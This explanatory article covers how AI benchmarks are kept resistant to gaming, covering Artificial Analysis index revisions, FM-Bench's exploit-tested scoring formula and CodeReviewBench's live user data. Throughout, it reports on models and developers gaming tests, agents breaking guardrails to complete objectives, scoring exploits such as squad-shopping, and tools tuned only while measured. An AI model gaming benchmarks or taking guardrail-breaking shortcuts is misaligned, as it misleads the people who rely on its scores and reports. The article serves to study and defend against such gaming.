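### Keeping the test secret

Kaggle's private split gives no feedback until the contest ends, so competitors can't tune their entries to it. Language-model benchmarks stay in use for months, and their questions have to stay secret the whole time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40%, and said it did so to prevent gaming. A test can count as private when only its answers are secret, as with the physics problems in that version, so developers could still practise on the questions or pay experts to solve them.

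Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read them. Outsiders can't check a private test like that, and private tests have faults too. For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or wrong questions in AA-Omniscience, its own largely private test of factual knowledge. For the office tasks in AA-Briefcase, the company publishes its prompts, the agent software and a small set of examples. Outsiders can examine the method, but they have to trust the company about the questions used for scoring.

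They also have to trust the developers. A tester usually sends questions to a commercial model through the developer's own servers, so the questions stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them.

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model to manage an imaginary football club for 20 years. In official rounds, a program generates each football world from a secret number. The organisers reveal the number when the round closes, so anyone can then replay every run and check the result. This works because a program can create a new world at almost no cost. Questions written by people are much more expensive. The 1,205 school mathematics problems in GSM1k, for example, cost $180,000.

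### Replacing the test

An organiser can also retire a test once models have learned it too well. Artificial Analysis did this repeatedly in 2026.

| Version | Removed | Added or upgraded | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | – |
| 4.1, June | IFBench | Harder versions of three tests | About 20% |
| 4.2, 4 September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
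| 4.3, 7 September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% |
| 5.0, 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, three revised tests | 60% |

Artificial Analysis usually removed tests because of saturation, which means that the leading models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5.2 nearly 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It suggests contamination and tuning to the tests as possible causes. The tests removed in January had long featured in companies' marketing, according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave saturation as its reason for dropping IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, and later the science questions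 in GPQA Diamond. The three tests it removed in October all had public questions, so removing them also raised the private share.

None of the ten tests in version 4.0 is in version 5 in its original form, although four remain as revised editions. Scores from the two versions are therefore barely comparable. Harder tests can also hide progress. GPT-5.2 led the index with 51 in January, and Claude Fable 5 scored 50 on version 4.3 in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1 in July, before the tests became harder. If a test has a weight of 10%, and a model scores 90% on it but 40% on its replacement, the switch alone lowers the model's index score by five points.

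Readers can't correct for this by subtracting a constant. The table uses July scores for two models. For Claude Opus 5, it uses a score that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in August, after a minor update to the marking. The later scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
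| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |

Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from one point to three, although neither model had changed.

A publisher can rerun current models on each new version, but that costs money, and old news stories and adverts will still show the old scores. Alternatively, it can link old and new tests through models tested on both, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. This lets Epoch AI report a single trend: the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

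The publisher also has to decide when to replace tests. Artificial Analysis held back updates over the summer to keep the index stable during several major launches, then released two versions in four days. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra on the first and tied with it on the second. Whoever chooses the replacement tests has considerable influence over the ranking, though nothing suggests that the company chose them for this effect. Good replacements are also hard to make, and Lambert thinks making them is harder than raising scores on existing tests.

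### Adding new questions continuously

LiveCodeBench is designed to avoid such abrupt replacements. It collects programming problems from competition websites and, as Ganhotra describes, groups them by date. Testers can then limit scoring to problems that appeared after a model's training data ended, which rules out memorised answers if the developer reports that date truthfully.

Adding newer problems makes a score harder to game but less stable as a measure. If a model solves 60% of the older problems and 45% of the newer ones, it may have memorised some of the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. Testing a second model whose training data include both periods can help tell which. If its score also drops by 15 points, the newer problems are probably harder.

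Dating the questions also doesn't prevent saturation or practice on the same type of problem. Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench in January, along with two tests without dated questions. New questions help only if they also keep getting harder.

### Making shortcuts cost points

On AutomationBench-AA, the test of business workflows, an agent scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that is true at the start and must stay true. Otherwise, its score is the share of the task's objectives that it completed. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule, but it completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in only 41.6% of workflows.

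The rule deters a shortcut only if the shortcut is risky enough. Suppose an agent can safely complete 60% of the objectives, while a shortcut would complete 90% but break a guardrail with probability q. The shortcut's expected score is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is higher than 0.6 if q is below one-third. If an agent can't complete anything safely, trying the shortcut can't lower its score, because breaking a guardrail and doing nothing both score zero. The rule also covers only the harms that somebody thought to list, and a faulty check can give good work a zero.

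Negative marks remove the free gamble. In its original form, AA-Omniscience gave one point for a correct answer, took one away for a false answer and gave nothing for declining. Guessing therefore paid only if the model was more than 50% likely to be right. In January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43%. But Gemini gave a false answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 58% for Claude, so their final scores were 13 and 10. (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines these rates as shares of all answers, but the scores only add up if they are shares of the questions the model didn't get right.)

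The current index counts accuracy and non-hallucination separately, with weights of 10% and 5%, so a weak model can raise its score with less certain guesses than a strong one needs. A model that gets 40% of the questions right and declines the rest gains from one more guess if it is at least 45% likely to be right. The threshold is 71% for a model that gets 80% right and 36% for one that gets 10% right. A penalty for wrong answers rewards models for being cautious, which makes them less useful to people who would rather have a likely answer than none.

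### Looking for exploits before release

The designers of FM-Bench tried to find loopholes in their scoring formula before they tested any language model. For a club that ends up with more than it started with, the formula is

score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

H is honours, such as league titles, V is the value the manager has added to the club, and M is the value of the squad, both in millions. The logarithms make each further title or million count for less than the last, so a manager can't win by pursuing only one of them.

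Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs to play the game. One acted at random, one did nothing, one followed sensible rules and one could see hidden information, such as players' true ability. They accepted a change to the formula only if it passed four tests:

- The programs still ranked in that order.
- The sensible program stayed well ahead of the passive one.
- The program with hidden information always had a positive score.
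- The top scores didn't bunch together.

The final formula counts players at 80% of their market value when it calculates the club's net worth, so paying 50 million for a player worth 50 million lowers net worth by 10 million. This discourages an exploit called squad-shopping, in which a manager buys players to raise the score rather than to improve the club. A variant without the discount was rejected because it brought the exploit back.

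Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the discount's effect on the total score in trials but have not proved it. Their formula leaves some room for the exploit. If a club with 900 million of added value and a squad worth 300 million buys that player, and he keeps his value for the last three seasons, which are the ones that count, it loses 0.1 points on added value and gains 0.7 on the squad. Wages and ageing would reduce the gain, but a developer who trained a model on this game could search for such purchases far more thoroughly than four programs did.

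This scoring system also provably prevents a manager with a failing club from doing better by getting fired early, which is possible in some other systems. Leaving early reduces a positive score and doesn't change a negative one. A manager with 60 points who gets fired halfway through keeps only 17.

These checks are quick to run when a program does all the scoring, since a laptop can simulate 20 years in 76 seconds. They are much harder to run on a benchmark that depends on human graders. They also find only the exploits that the designers' programs use.

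### Publishing the working

Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would have to report how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also publish a separate score for any part of a benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

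This would help readers decide how much to discount a score, though it wouldn't stop anyone from gaming it. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where readers currently have almost no information for judging the scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for its previous model. It gave no results for other companies' models and no details of how it had built or checked the test.

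An audit trail takes a lot of expert time and partly conflicts with keeping tasks private. A publisher can say how many private tasks were faulty without revealing the tasks, but an outsider can't confirm the count. Releasing retired questions, as FM-Bench does with its old worlds, allows a fuller check once the scores matter less.

### Publishing a profile

A publisher can also show the component scores beside the total or instead of it. Readers can then spot a trick that works on one test but would be hidden in an average, and they can see how much the ranking depends on the weights.

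*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares AI tools that comment on programmers' proposed code changes. Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers act on. Recall is the share of problems the tool had pointed out, among those developers fixed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| Place | Precision | F1 | Recall |
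|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cubic, 75.5% | Cubic, 57.6% | CodeRabbit, 49.9% |
| 2 | Greptile, 72.6% | Qodo, 53.0% | Qodo, 47.2% |
| 3 | Cursor, 68.6% | Gemini, 52.8% | Cubic, 46.6% |

A team that wants to avoid false alarms might choose Greptile, which isn't in the top five on F1. But a profile also gives sellers more results to choose from when they advertise. Across five ways of weighting precision and recall, 10 of the 15 tools made the top five at least once.

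The main objection to profiles is that readers will build their own total anyway, perhaps a worse one. People who need to pick a single model have to weigh its strengths somehow, and many will take a plain average. Even Wang and colleagues, who break FM-Bench results down into six abilities such as planning ahead and keeping useful notes, describe the winner by its average rank across them. Raschka addresses the same habit by warning readers not to rebuild the official total from category scores.

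Still, a total a reader builds for a particular job may be better than a general one, and developers can't easily optimise for thousands of private weightings. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* already offers a tool for building a custom benchmark and another that recommends models based on the user's priorities. Publishing both the profile and a total with stated weights seems safest, because readers without strong views get a considered default and everyone else can change the weights.

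### When the score depends on real users

CodeReviewBench has no answer key that a company could obtain in advance. Every day, it collects public code changes from GitHub and uses a language model to judge whether developers acted on each tool's suggestions. By 2026, it had judged more than 500,000 changes. To raise a score, a company has to influence what developers do, or at least the model's verdict on what they did. Zhang and colleagues list five ways a company could try to do this.

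| Way to game the score | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool mainly in projects that accept almost everything | At most 50 changes count per author, project and tool | A company can spread its tool over many easy projects |
| Word suggestions so that the judge matches them to later edits | Other judges and human experts check samples | Experts see only a tiny share |
| Flood developers with trivial suggestions | Ignored suggestions lower precision | Developers may accept trivial fixes, which count in full |
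| Create projects that ignore a rival's suggestions | The same cap of 50, plus monitoring | Someone with many accounts can get around the cap |
| Improve the tool only while testers are measuring | Measurement never stops | Very little |

Sabotage is a bigger danger for small tools. A tool needs 2,000 reviewed changes to enter the ranking, and the standard filters keep about 41% of changes, so a tool at the threshold would have about 820 left. Twenty fake projects with 50 changes each would add 1,000 more. If none of those changes followed the tool's suggestions, its precision would fall by more than half. An optional, stricter filter that requires several contributors per project would make this harder, but it would leave only 20% of the data. A sudden cluster of such projects would also look suspicious.

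Even without gaming, whether developers follow a tool's advice is an imperfect guide to how good the advice is. They may ignore good advice because they are busy, or follow poor advice because it's easy. Experts' ratings of 150 comments from 11 tools correlated at 0.69 with the automatic precision scores, but with so few tools, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. The data also come only from public projects, so a company with private code and stricter reviews might rank the tools differently.

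Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks. They disclose these interests and have released their code, and the GitHub activity behind the ranking is public. A sceptical rival can therefore recalculate the ranking, which isn't possible with a private test.
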